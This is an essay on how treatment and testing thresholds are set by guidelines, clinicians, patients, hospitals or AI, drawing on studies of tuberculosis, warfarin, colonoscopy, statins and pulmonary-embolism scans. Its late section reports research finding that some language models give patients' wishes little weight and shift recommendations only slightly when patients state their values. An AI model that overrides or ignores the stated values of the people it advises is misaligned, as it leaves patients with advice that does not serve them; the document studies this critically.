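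The case for following clinicians' own thresholds depends on clinicians predicting well, and Manski doubts that they do. He cites decades of psychological research in which statistical formulas predicted at least as accurately as experts, often even when the experts had extra information. One explanation is that experts find too many exceptions to the formula. But Manski doesn't conclude that doctors should simply obey guidelines. The research tested predictions, not judgements of how much each outcome matters to a patient, and a doctor with an inaccurate estimate can still make the right decision if the estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold. He describes guidelines and clinical judgement as two second-best systems.

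Shahn and Stensrud (2026) show in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* how trial data can limit what either side can claim. Suppose 80% of patients survive if everyone gets a treatment, 70% if nobody does, and 75% when doctors decide. Suppose also that no doctor's patients have a survival rate below 70%. Then at most half of patients can have a doctor whose decisions lead to better survival than treating everyone, because otherwise the average under doctors' decisions would be above 75%.

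Manski's argument supports leaving decisions to clinicians, which is different from building their threshold into software. In the example with 1,000 patients, a program given only the 8% average would treat nobody at a 10% threshold, whether that threshold came from a committee or from the clinician. Copying the threshold captures the clinician's values but not what the clinician saw in the examination room. A system that follows clinicians' thresholds must therefore still let them overrule it.

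### The thresholds researchers have measured

Tuberculosis is a good test because doctors often have to decide whether to treat patients who may have the disease even though microscopy shows no bacteria. In their review, de Rooij and colleagues found that most physicians say they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%. The expected-utility formula, using rates of death and illness, gives a threshold of about 2% to 3%. In a Rwandan study cited in the review, 28 clinicians gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5%, compared with a calculated 2.7%.

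A larger survey shows where some of the gap comes from. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, interviewed 242 mostly young physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Asked to score the two errors out of ten, the typical physician gave 9 to missing a case and 3 to treating someone without tuberculosis. That is a cost ratio of 3:1 and a threshold of 25%. The researchers then asked for the probabilities of death and illness and did the calculation themselves:

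| How the threshold was obtained | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' direct scores for the two errors | 3:1 | 25% |
| Published rates of death and illness | 16:1 | 5.9% |
| Physicians' own estimates of those rates | 33:1 | 2.9% |
| Physicians' own estimates, plus regret | 48:1 | 2.0% |

The physicians thought treatment killed 0.7% of patients, nearly eight times the published figure of 0.09%. But that mistake can't explain their high threshold, because the formula gives a threshold of only 2.9% even with their own estimates. They may be combining those estimates badly, or they may be considering things the formula leaves out, such as drug shortages or the chance of missing another disease.

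Doctors' thresholds also vary with the patient. de Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study that presented doctors with imaginary patients who had HIV and possible tuberculosis. The treatment threshold was 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient and 79.6% for a stable one. The direction of the difference makes sense because a stable patient can wait for more evidence, while an unstable one may die first. A guideline with a single cut-off would be badly wrong for at least one of these patients.

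What doctors say and what they do can also differ. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, compared doctors' stated and revealed thresholds for giving hospital patients drugs to prevent blood clots. The answers of 214 physicians surveyed at the Cleveland Clinic implied a threshold of 5.4%, but the records of 47,889 patients from the same hospitals revealed a threshold of 1.25%. Giving the drug became cost-effective at a risk of 1.0% and, ignoring cost, did more good than harm from a risk of 0.3%. A hospital that set its software by asking its doctors would have chosen a threshold more than four times the one they used in prescribing. The tuberculosis figures also come from doctors' answers to questions, so doctors may well treat at lower probabilities than they say.

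### Regret and dual-processing models

Psychologists and physicians have proposed anticipated regret as one explanation for why doctors depart from the expected-utility formula. A doctor who treats a well patient regrets the needless harm, H, and a doctor who leaves a sick patient untreated regrets the lost benefit, B. Minimising expected regret leads to the same threshold formula, but doctors supply the values of B and H by marking on two scales how much they would regret each error. In the expected-utility model, those values come from trials.

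Dual-processing models assume that people judge in two ways at once, one quick and intuitive and the other slow and analytical. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, built a treatment threshold from this idea. The analytical part works out p × B − (1 − p) × H, as before. The intuitive part ignores the probability and treats "sick" and "well" as equally likely, so it compares half the felt benefit, Bf, with half the felt harm, Hf. A weight γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 says how much the intuitive part counts. The doctor is indifferent when:

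γ × (Bf − Hf)/2 + (1 − γ) × [p × B − (1 − p) × H] = 0

Solving for p gives:

Dual-processing threshold = H/(B + H) + [γ / (2(1 − γ))] × (Hf − Bf)/(B + H)

The first term is the ordinary treatment threshold. The second term raises this threshold if the harm feels larger than the benefit and lowers it if the benefit feels larger. If γ is zero, intuition has no effect.

Their example is a patient who may have a blood clot in the lung. In a high-risk patient, anticoagulants reduce the chance of dying from a clot by 17.5 percentage points and cause life-threatening bleeding in 5%, so the ordinary threshold is 5/(5 + 17.5), or 22%. Suppose the doctor's last such patient bled badly, that harm now feels 10 points larger than benefit, and that γ is 0.77. The second term is then 74%, and the threshold rises to about 97%. That is close to the 95% certainty that most experts wanted before treating, according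 to Djulbegovic and colleagues. But if γ is 0.78, the threshold passes 100% and the doctor would never treat. A formula this sensitive can fit almost any behaviour after the fact, and Djulbegovic and colleagues describe it as semi-quantitative at best.

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tested the models by giving 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, six imaginary cases, three about a possible clot in the lung and three about acute myeloid leukaemia. In each set of three, the ratio of treatment's benefit to its harm was low in one case, intermediate in another and high in the third. The participants behaved broadly as a threshold model predicts. With the probability of a clot fixed at 50%, 98% would treat when the ratio was intermediate and 39% when it was low. The table shows how many decisions agreed with each model, and its bottom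 row combines all 246 decisions.

| Case | Expected utility | Regret | Dual processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot, intermediate ratio | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Clot, low ratio | 39% | 76% | 73% |
| Clot, high ratio | 100% | 90% | 73% |
| Leukaemia, intermediate ratio | 66% | 80% | 85% |
| Leukaemia, low ratio | 20% | 61% | 98% |
| Leukaemia, high ratio | 88% | 56% | 80% |
| All six | 68% | 76% | 85% |

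The dual-processing model fitted significantly better than the other two, but most of its lead over expected utility came from one leukaemia case. Without that case, the figures are 82% for dual processing, 79% for regret and 78% for expected utility. The regret and dual-processing models also had an advantage because they used each doctor's own regret ratings, whereas the expected-utility threshold was the same for everyone.

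Many doctors rejected the formula's advice after reading it. The instructions gave the probability above which treatment was justified, and 71% of the participants said they understood decision analysis. The researchers conclude that arithmetic mistakes don't explain the departures from the formula. Some of the doctors may have doubted that the published benefits and harms applied to the patient described.

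### Should an AI system copy regret?

If regret raises or lowers doctors' thresholds, a system that learns from their decisions will learn that effect too. The argument for allowing this is that regret is part of what people experience after a medical decision, and a calculation that ignores it may recommend something they are later unhappy with. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes regret as a link between intuition and deliberate reasoning, because feeling it requires imagining the outcome of the other choice. A doctor who does this before deciding has at least considered both possible errors.

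The clot example suggests the opposite conclusion. One patient's haemorrhage is very weak evidence of the next patient's risk, yet in the model it can move the threshold from 22% to 97%. The model also uses the doctor's regret, even though it is the patient who may die of the clot.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 15% probability of tuberculosis, which is below the physicians' 25% treatment threshold but above the 5.9% threshold calculated from published rates. About 150 of them would have the disease. At the published death rate of 55%, about 80 of those 150 would die if they stayed untreated, whereas treating all 1,000 patients would kill about one. Doctors can see a patient again and change their minds, so the real difference would be smaller, but it would have to be far smaller before fear of causing harm justified a 25% threshold.

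Djulbegovic and colleagues offer another defence of intuition, that it can limit wasteful treatment. The benefits of most approved treatments far outweigh their harms, so strict use of the formula would produce very low thresholds and a great deal of such treatment. But a health service worried about waste can include the cost of treatment in H, where everyone can see and debate it. Regret also doesn't reliably reduce treatment. In the South Asian survey, it lowered the threshold from 2.9% to 2.0% because the physicians expected to regret a death from missed tuberculosis more than one from needless treatment.

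An AI system should therefore copy clinicians' regret only where it reflects something the patient would care about. If a patient would find a bleed caused by a drug much harder to live with than a clot that nobody prevented, the doctor has a reason to raise the treatment threshold. A doctor who raises it because of a bleed they saw last week is biased, and software that learned from that decision would apply the bias to patients the doctor never met.

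### Cut-offs that doctors treat as zones

Doctors also seem to apply published cut-offs less strictly than software does. Rachamin, Markun and colleagues (2020), in *Guideline Concordance of Statin Treatment Decisions*, followed 8,060 Swiss general practice patients who were not taking statins. The European guideline recommended a statin if LDL cholesterol was above 2.6 mmol per litre in patients at high cardiovascular risk, or above 1.8 in those at very high risk. Of the 3,413 patients who qualified, only about 16% started one within a year. The odds of going untreated roughly doubled for each mmol per litre that a patient's cholesterol was closer to the cut-off. The doctors apparently took cholesterol into account, but treated the case for a statin as getting gradually stronger above the cut-off.

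There are two good reasons for clinical AI to follow clinicians' own thresholds. First, a patient near the threshold gains little from either choice, so a mistake there does little harm. Second, cholesterol readings vary by about 20% because of the laboratory and the patient's own biology, so someone who measures 2.8 mmol/L may have a true level below 2.6.

Measurement error can't justify most of the undertreatment, however. Half of the untreated patients were at least 1.3 mmol per litre above their cut-off. For someone at high risk, whose cut-off is 2.6, that means a reading of 3.9 or more, and a true value 20% lower would still be above 3.1. Some patients will have refused a statin. Rachamin and colleagues couldn't tell whether doctors had decided against prescribing one or forgotten about it, so a system that copied these decisions would treat forgetting as a preference.

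Software could allow for clinicians' caution near the cut-off without copying their neglect of patients well above it. For readings near the cut-off, it could suggest measuring again, as doctors often do already. In the study of blood pressure alerts, clinicians most often overrode an alert because they planned to repeat the measurement. For readings well above the cut-off, the software could plainly recommend treatment.

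### Common practice and good practice

The main objection to following clinicians is that what doctors usually do may not be what they should do. *Position* (2026) cites large studies in which doctors followed guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Outdated training probably explains some of the shortfall. But *Position* also cites evidence that physicians may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives, which is hard to explain by ignorance or lack of care.

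*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes how a system could learn the wrong lesson from doctors' overrides. In its hypothetical example, 50 primary care doctors see a correct recommendation to start a heart failure drug, and 35 override it because they aren't confident about managing the drug. A system that treats every override as evidence that the advice is wrong would stop recommending the drug, even though the doctors need training or support. Agreement can mislead too, since a doctor who accepts 95% of all recommendations reveals almost nothing by accepting any one of them.

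A small experiment suggests that some departures from guidelines are oversights. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians working without AI followed 50.5% of the relevant guideline recommendations, mostly because they left out tests, treatments or safety checks. On specialist cases, AI suggestions raised the figure from 30.2% to 60.4%. If the physicians had left those items out on purpose because their thresholds were higher, they would presumably have rejected the suggestions. They did not accept every suggestion; they rejected, for example, a thyroid drug that the AI proposed before a confirmatory test.

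Defenders can reply that a system needn't copy any single doctor. When a developer pools thousands of decisions, the errors of doctors who are too cautious and doctors who are too bold partly cancel. The Cleveland Clinic figures seem to support this, since the pooled threshold of 1.25% was close to the cost-effective 1.0%. But the pooled threshold describes individual decisions badly. Only 26% of the patients had a risk above 1.25%, yet 61% received the drug, so at least a third of all patients got the drug with a risk below the threshold.

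The doctors' threshold may also not have been entirely their own. A 2024 version of the study, *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, looked at physicians who used the hospital's decision tool, which labelled patients high-risk at 0.75% or above. Their revealed threshold was 0.55%, and they gave the drug to 48% of patients, compared with 76% among physicians who didn't use the tool. If software shapes decisions this much, a new system that learns from those decisions will partly copy the existing tool.

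Pooling also can't remove a mistake that most doctors share. The eightfold overestimate of deaths from tuberculosis treatment was the median of 242 physicians' answers, so asking more physicians would not have corrected it. A developer can avoid that error by asking clinicians only how bad each outcome is and taking the probabilities from research.

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tested a way to pool judgements of harm. Groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, listed the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act, discussed them, and divided 100 points among them. The share of points given to needless action became the threshold. For drug-resistant tuberculosis, four groups reached thresholds between 50% and 53%, although individuals within each group differed widely. For changing HIV treatment,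 two groups set thresholds of 24% and 42%. When some of the tuberculosis groups made decisions about imaginary patients, their choices implied a threshold of 36%, so even a group's pooled threshold depends on how researchers measure it.

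## The case for thresholds set by patients or institutions

The doctors and students in these studies were scoring harms that would happen to other people. On a third view, neither guideline panels nor clinicians' habits should determine how harms are weighed against each other. When a drug prevents strokes but causes bleeds, how much worse a stroke is than a bleed depends on the life of the person taking it, and doctors don't learn the answer in training. Doctors already have legal duties to inform patients about such choices, and supporters of this view think software should go further and use the patient's own weighting.

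Hospitals and health services also have a claim to set thresholds, because their resources are limited. Scanning one patient may delay another's scan. The first patient has little reason to consider that delay and the doctor sees only part of it, so the people who manage the scanner arguably have to take it into account.

Researchers have compared patients with doctors many times and usually found that the two groups weigh the outcomes differently, so it matters who sets the ratio.

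### How patients' and doctors' tradeoffs differ

Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 physicians and 61 patients in Nova Scotia about warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation but causes bleeding. The patients did not have atrial fibrillation, but their heart disease put them at high risk of it. Each participant considered 100 people, 12 of whom would have a stroke within two years without treatment and 4 with warfarin. The interviewers varied the number of extra severe bleeds to find the most each participant would accept to prevent those 8 strokes. On average, physicians accepted 10.3 and patients 17.4. The patients' true average was probably higher, since 57% accepted 22 extra bleeds, the highest number the interviewers asked about.

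The formula for preventive drugs, (h × w)/RRR, converts these answers into thresholds. The interviewers used trial figures of 2 extra bleeds per 100 people over two years and a 68% reduction in strokes, so h is 2% and RRR is 0.68. The weight of a bleed compared with a stroke, w, is 8/10.3 = 0.78 for physicians and 8/17.4 = 0.46 for patients. The threshold is therefore a two-year stroke risk of 2.3% for physicians and 1.4% for patients.

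At the 12% risk used in the interviews, both average thresholds favour warfarin, so the gap between them affects only people at much lower risk. Individual answers differed far more than the averages did. In a commentary published with the study, Tom Fahey notes that they ranged from 1 to 22 bleeds in both groups, which corresponds to thresholds from about 24% down to 1%. A system that used the average patient's ratio would still give many patients advice that didn't fit their values.

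The gap between the groups may also be partly an artefact of the interviews, because one interviewer saw all the patients, another saw all the physicians, and the patients' interviews lasted longer. In *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, a protocol for repeating the study with better methods, the researchers acknowledge that the two groups may have understood the options differently. But the patients' ratio of 2.2 bleeds to one stroke is close to the result in *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, where patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull.

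Patients and professionals also disagree about tests. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 professionals about CT scans that look for bowel cancer and for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. A false alarm on the scan leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The researchers found how many extra false alarms each person would accept for one extra detection. That number is a cost ratio, so it converts directly into a threshold for colonoscopy:

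| Target | Professionals' ratio | Professionals' threshold | Patients' ratio | Patients' threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 6:1 | 14% | 22:1 | 4% |
| Cancer | 1,250:1 | 0.08% | 4,250:1 | 0.02% |

Someone with a 10% chance of a polyp would have a colonoscopy under the patients' threshold but not under the professionals'.

The cancer figures are harder to take literally. The average person in the exercise had a 0.2% chance of cancer, which is above both thresholds, so both groups' answers imply that everyone should skip the scan and go straight to colonoscopy. Boone and colleagues told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in 1 person in 500. At that rate, 4,250 needless colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for one extra cancer found. Many participants probably wanted to find cancer whatever the harm, and 38% of patients, compared with 6% of professionals,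 refused to trade any cancer detection for fewer needless colonoscopies.

Patients want more treatment than doctors do in some decisions and less in others. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 comparisons in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* and found that patients generally gave more weight to benefits and doctors to side effects. But in Dutch results for endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb, the direction of the difference depended on the treatment. Patients were more inclined to have internal radiotherapy after surgery, accepting surgery alone only at a recurrence risk of up to 2%, while doctors accepted up to 10%. Patients were less inclined to add chemotherapy to radiotherapy, wanting it to raise five-year survival by 10 percentage points, while doctors wanted 5. In an Australian lung cancer study, the two groups'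 typical answers were identical. A developer therefore can't turn doctors' thresholds into patients' thresholds by moving them all in one direction.

Patients and physicians can also disagree about cost. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?*, asked 1,784 people with type 2 diabetes and 168 physicians in China to choose between hypothetical drugs. Patients gave monthly cost twice as much weight as any other feature, whereas physicians gave the most weight to the risk of low blood sugar. For a drug that protects the heart, patients would pay an extra 277 yuan ($39) a month, but physicians thought 864 yuan ($121) was reasonable. A system that learned its ratio from these physicians would recommend drugs that many of the patients would not choose to buy.

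### Asking each patient

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, a 2024 essay by Yu, Healey and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reviews several ways decision analysts measure a patient's values. In one of these, the standard gamble, the patient compares living in poor health for certain with a gamble between normal health and death. Suppose a patient finds living with disability after a stroke as attractive as a gamble with a 70% chance of normal health and a 30% chance of death. If death counts as 0 and normal health as 1, life after the stroke is worth 0.7, a loss of 0.3. If the same patient values life after a severe bleed at 0.9, the loss from the bleed is 0.1, so the stroke is three times as bad.

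In another method, the time trade-off, patients say how much time in good health they consider equal to a longer time in poor health. In a discrete choice experiment, such as the Chinese diabetes study, people choose repeatedly between pairs of options, and researchers infer their values from the choices.

These methods take time. The Nova Scotia patient interviews lasted 64 minutes on average, including consent and a test of mental function. The diabetes questionnaire took patients 15 to 20 minutes, so a doctor who went through it with 20 patients a day would need at least five hours. *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk* describes a much shorter method that doctors used at a Polish clinic. The doctor explains what a stroke and a major bleed are, then shows the patient a card numbered from 0 to 12 and asks how many major bleeds they would accept to prevent one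 major stroke.

With the Nova Scotia figures for warfarin, the threshold is 2.9% divided by the number the patient picks, so picking 1 gives a threshold of 2.9% and picking 4 gives about 0.7%. Patients whose two-year stroke risk is above 2.9% would get the same advice whichever number they picked, unless they picked 0. A system could save most of the time this takes by checking only that these patients are willing to take the drug, and asking for a number only when it could change the recommendation.

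If each patient supplies a ratio, two people with the same risk can get different advice. This may be fair if they want different things, but it is unfair if their answers reflect how well they understood the question. In Boone and colleagues' study, the patients who refused to trade were older, had lower incomes and had left school earlier than the others. If some of them had misunderstood the harms, a system that followed their answers would send more poor and less educated people for needless colonoscopies.

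Some patients can't answer, so the ratio has to come from someone else. Devereaux and colleagues excluded people who had limited English or scored low on the test of mental function, but a clinic has to treat them too.

### One ratio for the whole hospital

A hospital committee can settle on a ratio in a few meetings, and every patient then gets advice based on it. The committee could choose the ratio by answering a question that Mittman and colleagues asked physicians, which was how many patients they would treat to prevent one blood clot. To get a threshold, the researchers divided 1 by the answer and then by the drug's effectiveness, 46%. Someone willing to treat 100 patients has a threshold of 2.2%, compared with 8.7% for someone willing to treat only 25.

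Mittman and colleagues discarded two answers, 2,000 and 1,000,000, because these would have influenced the results too much. A committee can't easily discard a member's answer, but it can use the median, which one extreme answer barely moves.

Yu and colleagues warn that voting is inherently limited as a way of combining people's values, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A committee that only has to pick a number largely avoids this problem. If every member prefers numbers closer to their own, the median of their choices beats any alternative in a head-to-head vote, though it will still be wrong for many individual patients.

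Who sits on the committee matters more than how it votes. Yu and colleagues give the example of a 14-year-old boy whose height is at the 10th percentile, with no known cause. His peak growth hormone level on testing is 8, which is below the usual American cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 used in many other countries. The specialist might weigh two years of daily injections and rare side effects against little or no extra height. The boy might think that even a possible 2 cm is worth the trouble, and the insurer may disagree with both of them. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the case as the physician, as the insurance company and as the parents. Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, has since argued that medical AI is not neutral, using a case in which only the frame of reference changes. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that the AI's judgement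 changed with the frame of reference.

A hospital also has its own interests. Earning a fee for each procedure gives it a reason to set a low threshold, and a fixed budget gives it a reason to set a high one. Patients could object to a self-serving ratio only if the hospital published it. Ideally, the hospital would also publish the committee's reasons, as NICE does.

A hospital buying an AI system also needs to know what priorities the system already has. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, some tools may put saving money first, while others favour patient autonomy or aggressive treatment. Kohane and colleagues have proposed labels that would report how a system behaves on test cases involving value judgements. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* points out that a model might make choices that most insurers would agree with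 but most patients would not, which a committee would want to know before buying it.

### Showing the risk and leaving the decision open

A system can also display the risk without recommending anything, so the patient and clinician set the ratio themselves. This takes no developer time, but the clinician has to explain the number and decide what to do about it. Advice will also vary between clinicians, and patients who are confident enough to argue may do better than those who aren't.

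*A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (Benda, Desai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people find a risk figure hard to use. The researchers showed patients and health professionals a tool that predicts depression after childbirth and recommends a mental health referral when the risk is above 30%. Patients struggled to see what the percentages meant in practice or why action should start at 30%. One health professional, imagining a nurse who sees a risk of 32%, asked, "But what do I do with this information?" The nurse might call the obstetrician, a social worker or a psychiatrist. This tool had a threshold, so a percentage without one would presumably leave people even less sure.

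A better display might show the ratio at which the decision changes. For someone with a 2% risk of stroke over two years, the Nova Scotia figures imply that warfarin is worthwhile if a stroke is at least 1.5 times as bad as a severe bleed. The patient would then only have to say whether they consider a stroke at least that much worse. This would take less time than a full interview, though someone would have to test whether patients understand the question.

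### The priorities a language model already has

Language models give medical advice even when no patient or hospital has set a ratio. Developers hire people to write and rank answers during training, and this work partly shapes how the models behave. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 such contractors for InstructGPT, an early model.

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built VALUEPRISM, a test of 50 dilemmas, to compare models' priorities with physicians'. Each dilemma, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will, has two medically reasonable options. Twenty-five US physicians answered every dilemma once, and 12 models answered every dilemma ten times. In 24 dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times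 out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and models were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians.

Each model's uniform answers don't show that models are more rigid than people, because one physician asked the same question ten times might be just as consistent. The models also differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. But a hospital that installs only one model loses that variation. If 100 patients face a dilemma that splits physicians 55 to 45, their advice depends on which doctor they see, and they can ask for a second opinion. A single model would probably give nearly all of them the same answer. Supporters of guidelines would welcome that consistency, but a guideline panel chooses its priorities deliberately, whereas the hospital may not know which priorities the model's answers reflect.

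The results on autonomy are worrying for anyone who thinks patients should set the ratio. Chandak and colleagues used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to four principles of medical ethics. Four of the 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave respect for the patient's wishes only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These percentages are rough, because when other physicians re-labelled which principles each option served, the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models. The models furthest from the physicians remained largely the same, however. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic centres, and developers have since released newer models. VALUEPRISM measures priorities among principles, which can't be converted into a cost ratio.

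A hospital could consult several models and show doctors where they disagree. Chandak and colleagues point out that someone would still have to choose which models to include and how to count their votes, and those choices are value judgements too.

Telling the model what the patient wants is simpler, but *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) found that this had a limited effect. Basu gave four models two cases, one about a patient on chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Most trials included a statement from the patient, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment was, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (The paper also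 gives the range as 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its index.) DeepSeek-R1's recommendations always moved in the direction the patient's statement implied, while Gemini 3 Pro's did so 62.5% of the time.

In these two cases, choosing a different model could change the advice more than a typical statement from the patient did. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 on the scale, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

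Two cases are far too few to show how models behave in general. Basu ran each combination only once, and the models rated the aggressiveness of their own advice. A small shift isn't always a mistake, because a model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point, and a patient with chest discomfort who prefers natural remedies may still need a heart test. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the size of the shifts.

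Basu used one of the cases to test six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better to the patient's stated values. The most successful, such as making the model score each treatment against those values, raised the share of shifts in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, a gain of one statement out of eight that could easily be chance. Asking the model to list the patient's values first slightly reduced its response. Basu expressed the values in words, but a developer could instead give the model a numerical cost ratio.

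### Unstable answers and shared resources

Critics doubt that patients have stable ratios. In Boone and colleagues' study, about a third of the participants who at first refused to trade changed their minds after a reminder of the harms. In the Nova Scotia interviews, a second question produced different thresholds from the first. Interviewers fixed warfarin's harm at 2 extra bleeds per 100 people and asked how many strokes the drug would have to prevent. The patients' average answer, 1.8, implies a threshold of 2.6%, nearly double the 1.4% from the first question. The physicians' average, 2.5, implies 3.7% instead of 2.3%. Some of the difference may come from a dislike of taking warfarin at all, which counts for more when the drug prevents few strokes.

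However, patients had the lower threshold on both questions, and Devereaux and colleagues cite several studies in which people's thresholds stayed stable over time. Doctors' answers aren't obviously steadier, since the Cleveland Clinic physicians' stated threshold was far from their revealed one. The instability is a good reason not to store a patient's ratio and apply it for years. A doctor can show the patient what their answer leads to, let them reconsider, and ask again after an event such as a serious bleed, which may change how they feel about having another.

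Shared resources are a more serious problem for individual thresholds. Suppose a hospital has too few colonoscopy slots, and each one it uses harms other patients by an amount C because they wait longer. Colonoscopy is then worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H + C, which gives:

Threshold with a shared cost = (H + C) / (H + B)

If using a slot harms other patients as much as a needless colonoscopy harms the person who has it, C equals H and the threshold doubles. It rises from about 4% to 9% for a patient whose ratio of B to H is 22:1, and from 14% to 29% for one whose ratio is 6:1. The patient sets that ratio, and the hospital decides how much to add for the people waiting.

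But this arrangement rewards patients who exaggerate. Someone who insists that a missed cancer is 4,250 times as bad as a needless colonoscopy would go ahead of a patient at higher risk who gave a more moderate answer. Where colonoscopy slots are scarce, the hospital should therefore use one published ratio to decide who is offered one. Patients who want fewer tests can still decline, which frees a slot for someone else. Patients don't compete for warfarin, so a hospital has much less reason to overrule a patient who would accept more bleeds, or fewer, than its committee would.

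## Inferring a clinician's threshold from decisions

A hospital that wants its software to follow its own doctors' thresholds has to find out what they are. Asking the doctors is unreliable, as the Cleveland Clinic physicians showed when their answers did not match their prescriptions. Economists and computer scientists have developed several ways to infer thresholds from records of past decisions instead. All of these methods are difficult to apply because a decision depends both on how bad the doctor thought each error would be and on how likely the doctor thought the disease was, and hospital records seldom include that estimate of likelihood.

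### The marginal patient

Suppose a doctor orders a scan whenever the chance of a positive result is above 3%. Most scanned patients will have a chance well above 3%, so the test yield (the share of scans that come back positive) will also be above 3%. But among patients the doctor only just decided to scan, about 3% will test positive. We can therefore infer the doctor's threshold from the yield among these marginal patients.

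Two doctors can have the same overall yield, meaning the share of their scans that are positive, but different thresholds. One doctor might scan 50 patients with a 12% chance of a positive result and 50 with a 2% chance, while another scans 100 patients with a 7% chance. Both have a yield of 7%, but the first doctor's threshold is 2% or lower, and the second's could be as high as 7%.

Records don't show which patients were marginal, so an analyst has to guess. One way is to estimate each patient's chance of getting a scan from age, medical history and so on. Some patients with a low estimated chance are scanned anyway, presumably because the doctor noticed something that isn't in the record. If what the doctor noticed was only just enough to justify ordering the scan, the patient was marginal.

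The analyst also has no results for the patients the doctor didn't scan, which is known as the selective labels problem. The analyst can't assume that these patients resemble scanned patients with the same record, because the doctor saw both groups and may have had a good reason to scan only one.

### CT scans for pulmonary embolism

*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to CT scans for pulmonary embolism. The researchers studied 1.9 million emergency department visits between 2000 and 2009 by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Doctors ordered a scan at 3.8% of visits. About 6.9% of those scans led to a hospital admission with a diagnosis of embolism, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

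The tenth of doctors who scanned least did so at 1.7% of visits, and the tenth who scanned most at 8.2%. The share of scans that were positive fell by about a third of a percentage point for each extra percentage point of patients scanned. This pattern is consistent with lower thresholds among the doctors who scan most. If they simply had sicker patients, a larger share of their scans should have been positive.

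To measure the thresholds, Abaluck and colleagues built a selection model, a statistical model that allows for the missing results. It treats each patient's chance of a positive scan as the sum of the risk factors in the record, the average risk of that doctor's patients, and whatever only the doctor could see. The doctor orders a scan if the total is above a personal threshold, τ (tau). Among scanned patients, this gives:

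Expected yield = τ + selection term + weighting error

The selection term is zero for marginal patients and grows as the record makes a scan more likely. The weighting error is the gap between how much a patient's risk factors matter and how much the doctor's decisions imply they matter. The researchers treated as marginal the tenth of scanned patients whose records made a scan least likely. They used those patients' yields to estimate the threshold τ for doctors who had such patients, and used the model for the other doctors.

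Abaluck and colleagues assume that doctors order these scans only to find embolisms and that a negative scan has no value. This is reasonable here because a negative result rarely points to a different treatment. They also assume that each doctor applies the same threshold to all their patients. Their strongest assumption is that the information only doctors can see varies in the same way for all of them, so no doctor reads symptoms better than another. When they relaxed this assumption in a separate analysis, their results barely changed.

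Doctors' thresholds averaged a 5.6% chance of a positive scan, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. This spread is very wide, given that an average of 6.9% of scans were positive. Less experienced doctors had lower thresholds, and so did doctors in regions with high medical spending, but such characteristics explained little of the variation.

Abaluck and colleagues also calculated the threshold that would be best for society. They put the cost of a scan at $300 and the medical benefit of treating an embolism at $25,000, and subtracted the cost and risks of treatment. They also assumed that 4% of patients without an embolism would have a positive scan. The best threshold was 6.2%, and 84% of doctors were below it, which means they overtested. The average threshold was only slightly lower, at 5.6%, because a minority of doctors with very high thresholds pulled it up. The median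 is about 4.5% on the skewed distribution that the researchers assumed.

The 84% figure depends heavily on the false-positive rate, for which Abaluck and colleagues knew of only one published estimate. The last column of the table converts the average doctor's 5.6% chance of a positive scan into a chance of actually having an embolism, using the paper's 83% sensitivity for the scan.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Best threshold | Doctors who overtest | Embolism risk at the average threshold |
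|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.2% | 84% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 5.0% | 67% | 3.3% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 10% | 6.7% |

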